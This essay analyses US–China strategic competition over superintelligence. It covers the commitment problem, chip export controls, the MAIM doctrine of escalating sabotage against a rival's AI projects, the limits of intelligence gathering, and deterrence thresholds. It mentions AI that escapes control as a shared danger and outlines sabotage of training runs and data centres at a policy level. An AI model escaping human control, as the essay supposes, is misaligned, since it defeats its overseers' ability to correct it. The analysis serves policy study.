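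Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The weakening state has a 60 percent chance of winning if it fights now, so war is worth 50 to it. Once its rival has grown stronger, its chance of winning falls to 20 percent and war is worth only 10. The rising state could promise it a permanent share of 55, and both would be better off than if they fought now. But the rising state could later cut that share to 10, and the weakening state would gain nothing by fighting. Expecting this, the weakening state attacks now.

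Coercion can happen even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken. An American president could sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against China, but the United States could still break that promise later. Something handed over today, such as a model's weights, would be worth more to Beijing because Washington could not take it back.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro extended the theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Shifts in power often come from investments that a state chooses to make, such as a weapons programme. If a rival can see the investment clearly and would attack to stop it, the state has no reason to start, and war is avoided. War becomes a risk when the investment is hard to see, because the state may hope to finish in secret and its rival may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Automated research is hard to see because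 a company can hand its experiments over to AI without putting up new buildings.

### When coercion looks worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, L the loss if it does, s the share of that loss the action would avert, and K the cost of the action, including the risk of escalation. Coercion looks attractive when

p × L × s > K

The state incurs K whether or not its fear was justified, because the rival may retaliate in either case. The table uses invented numbers and sets both L and the harm from a major war at 100, so a 5 percent chance of war adds 5 to K.

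| Action | Share of loss averted | Direct cost | Chance of major war | K | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 10 percent | 1 | 0.5 percent | 1.5 | 15 percent |
| Covert sabotage | 15 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 6 | 40 percent |
| Missile strike on data centres | 30 percent | 5 | 30 percent | 35 | Never worthwhile |

The answers depend heavily on L. If leaders believed that a rival's victory would be twice as bad as a major war, sabotage would be worthwhile at a probability of 20 percent and the missile strike at 58 percent.

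There are only theoretical arguments about whether superintelligence would be that decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that a state with sole access to it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that even very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop all of them in flight. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, the state that comes second in AI can still protect itself from invasion, which makes L smaller.

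But leaders act on what they believe L to be. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

### Export controls

Chip controls pass the test most easily because they cost little and are unlikely to start a war, but they work slowly. Suppose they cut the growth of China's computing power from 100 percent a year to 50 percent. China would have 93 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had after three months, 75 percent after a year, and 42 percent after three years. If a government tightened controls only once automation was obvious, with less than a year to go, its rival would lose little computing power. To have much effect, controls have to begin years before the signs appear.

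Controls do not stop a rival from improving its algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials in Washington said R1 had surprised them.

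Early controls can also worsen the commitment problem. If Beijing expects them to widen the American lead every year, it has more reason to act soon. It can also retaliate. In 2023, nine months after Washington's first broad chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could do that most directly by cutting off Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and doing so could start a major war.

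### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), contains the best-known proposal for managing these temptations. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang is the Meta executive whose November 2026 essay warned about self-improving AI. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence with preventive sabotage.

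Under MAIM, states find two outcomes intolerable: a rival keeps control of a superintelligence and can dominate everyone else, or it loses control and endangers everyone. A state that fears either outcome has a reason to stop the rival's project, so even a promise of peaceful intentions would not reassure it.

Under the proposed response, a state would escalate in steps, giving the rival a chance to back down after each one. It would begin with espionage and then covertly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would move to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then to physical attacks on the data centre. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

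The name MAIM is meant to recall mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. Under MAIM, however, a state strikes before its rival's project succeeds, not in response to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The proposal relies on rivals being able to see each other's projects. Frontier data centres are hard to hide, and most AI companies are easy to spy on because their security is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja give one clear red line, an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They say most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. By their definition, Anthropic had not crossed the line in October 2026, since its staff described AI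 mainly as an assistant.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The prediction that frightened states will consider sabotage follows from the commitment problem, but the claim that their threats would produce stability is much harder to support.

### What a foreign government could see

A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not whether people or AI systems choose the experiments inside it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only narrow the acceleration factor to between 1.3 and 3, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

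Arnold describes how such a service could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. Progress is harder to judge when the work is spread over many companies and sites, and each government could plant false information to make its own progress look slow.

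Arnold expects Chinese spies to have an easier task than American spies, because American companies have poor security and China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese developers release more of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but the released models do not show how a company runs its research.

Spies inside a company's network could find better evidence than satellites can provide, such as logs of who approves experiments. But the same access might also let them steal the model, and a company that discovered them could not tell whether they had come for the evidence or the model. A government could therefore alarm its rival even if it was spying only to reassure itself.

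Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine that recommends sabotage makes each misreading more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to exchange information and inspect data centres, with the threat of sabotage as the reason to agree. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it has to obtain those inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses it. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

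### What sabotage would buy

Sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis points out that companies track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good copy of the model. Destroying hardware is also difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a company's chips and research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take about six weeks longer.

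Physical attacks would do more damage, but Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

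Tabletop exercises suggest the same thing. Abecassis reports that American and Chinese players in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen any combination of spying, cyberattacks and physical strikes halt AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcomes depend on the organisers' assumptions about what an attack can achieve. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what leaders might try than of what would work.

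Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some evidence of how a rival might respond, though reactors and centrifuges differ greatly from software. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb. An AI company that moved its research to hidden sites after an attack would be harder to watch.

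A delay helps the trailing state more when the gap between the rivals is small. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, while President Trump's 2026 estimate was a year to a year and a half. Delaying American research by six months would erase the smaller lead, but only a third to a half of the larger one. A state far behind would have to repeat its attacks, and each one would give its target more reason to retaliate.

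Stealing the leader's model could close the gap faster. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that theft should itself count as a MAIM attack, because it narrows the capability gap. Theft is also much less likely than bombing to start a war, so a trailing state would probably try it first.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A company that fears attack must spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research. If its government rejects all talks and hardens the project, rivals learn something about its intentions. Both points are plausible, but the second depends on a doubtful inference, since a government may harden a data centre only because a rival has threatened to attack it.

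### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make the more basic objection that a rival's threat to destroy a state's AI programme gives the state little reason to halt it, because the state loses the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still push a state towards safer methods.

Suppose fully automated research would be worth 100 to a state, and slower research led by people would be worth 60. If rivals attack only automated research, and a successful attack destroys its whole value, the state does better with research led by people once the chance of a successful attack exceeds 40 percent. If rivals demand that the state stop all AI research, stopping is worth 0, so the state will continue unless an attack is certain to succeed. MAIM therefore has a chance of working only if rivals tolerate research led by people and can tell it apart from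 automated research.

The state making the threat also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent an attack.

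Judging by past cases, open attacks between the United States and China are unlikely. Israel struck nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States struck Iran in 2025, but none of these targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. Covert action is more plausible because, as Mueller points out, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain secret, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment.

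A threat also needs a threshold that the other side understands. AI takes over research gradually, and a company can always go slightly further without giving rivals an obvious moment to respond. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Even a company with full access to its own records can struggle to tell where the line is, as Anthropic's dispute over 1.97 and 2 showed. Abecassis thinks fully automated research is too late a threshold because it would leave almost no time to react. He prefers limits on advanced chipmaking or on large concentrations of computing power. A foreign government could see those far more easily, but the limits would also block many harmless uses of AI.

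Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threshold can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But vagueness is safer when everyone can recognise the forbidden act. A government would know at once that its grid had failed, while it might never learn when a rival's research became autonomous.

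*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in the basic game both sides choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

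The result about repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other's cheating. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. This does not contradict Root's model, because an equilibrium in which both states keep sabotaging each other is very different from one in which the threat of sabotage persuades both to hold back. Models like these show what follows from a set of payoffs, but leaders may see those payoffs differently.

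### Acting on weak evidence

A short lead time makes coercion more tempting even if the evidence is no stronger. In the earlier table, covert sabotage averts 15 percent of a loss of 100 but causes the state a loss of 6. If a state believes there is a 45 percent chance that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and expects to know for certain in three months, acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.45 × 15 − 6, or 0.75.

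If sabotage will still work in three months, the state should wait and act only if the danger turns out to be real, for an expected benefit of 0.45 × (15 − 6), or about 4. If sabotage will be useless by then, waiting is worth nothing and the state does slightly better by acting now, although more than half the time it would be attacking a project that posed no such danger.

Slower and milder measures also lose value as the lead time shrinks. Export controls that need three years to have a large effect are no use against a danger six months away. Fear of a fast takeoff therefore pushes a state towards more violent measures when it has the least time to check its evidence.

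Arnold describes a spiral in which each state thinks its rival sees it as close to superintelligence, so each expects an attack and has a reason to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr thinks superintelligence will probably emerge from many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and he expects discoveries to take years to turn into military power. If so, no state would face a single moment when it had to act or accept defeat. He also cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and value wide use of AI as much as having the best models. Gradual progress is the strongest reason to doubt that leaders will feel pressure to attack, but it is a forecast, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will reject it.

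He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and that each make its own harder to cripple. The United States could spread out its data centres, add spare capacity and improve its cyber defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. In the condition for coercion, resilience lowers s, the share of the loss that an attack could avert.

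Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Better security for model weights poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because stopping theft also takes away a rival's best way to catch up and perhaps its best view of what a company is doing. The case for securing weights is still strong, since criminals and terrorists could steal them too. Dispersing and hardening whole data centres is more provocative, and would be most likely to frighten a rival if a government did it suddenly after an alarming report.

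### When an announcement becomes a trigger

The news that persuades Washington to act could also persuade Beijing. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 20 percent chance of a decisive American advantage. They think an American company would announce a dramatic acceleration 90 percent of the time if that advantage were coming, and 30 percent of the time even if it were not, because companies exaggerate for investors. After an announcement, the analysts should raise their estimate to 43 percent, which is above the 40 percent at which sabotage becomes worthwhile in the earlier table.

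Anthropic published its November determination for prospective investors, but people in Beijing could read it too. METR's assessment should have reassured a Chinese reader who was looking for signs of fully autonomous research. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a reader who feared the worst could not check whether any bottleneck would prevent it.

A government's response to the news may alarm a rival more than the news does. If Washington directed computing power to AI companies and closed their laboratories to foreigners, Chinese leaders might see a national effort to advance AI as fast as possible, even if the purpose was defence. American officials could make the same mistake about China. Zhipu's goal of a "fully self-training" model would look much more threatening to them if the Chinese government began paying for it.

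Hiding an acceleration in AI research might be no safer than disclosing it, because a rival that discovers it through espionage has good reason to wonder why the state hid it. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety, and that a state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. A government can accept Brundage's warning about speed and still adopt Kreps's advice about openness.

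Advance notice through the incident channel would make an announcement less of a shock, but it would not solve the commitment problem. Chinese leaders would still have no way to hold a stronger United States to its promises.
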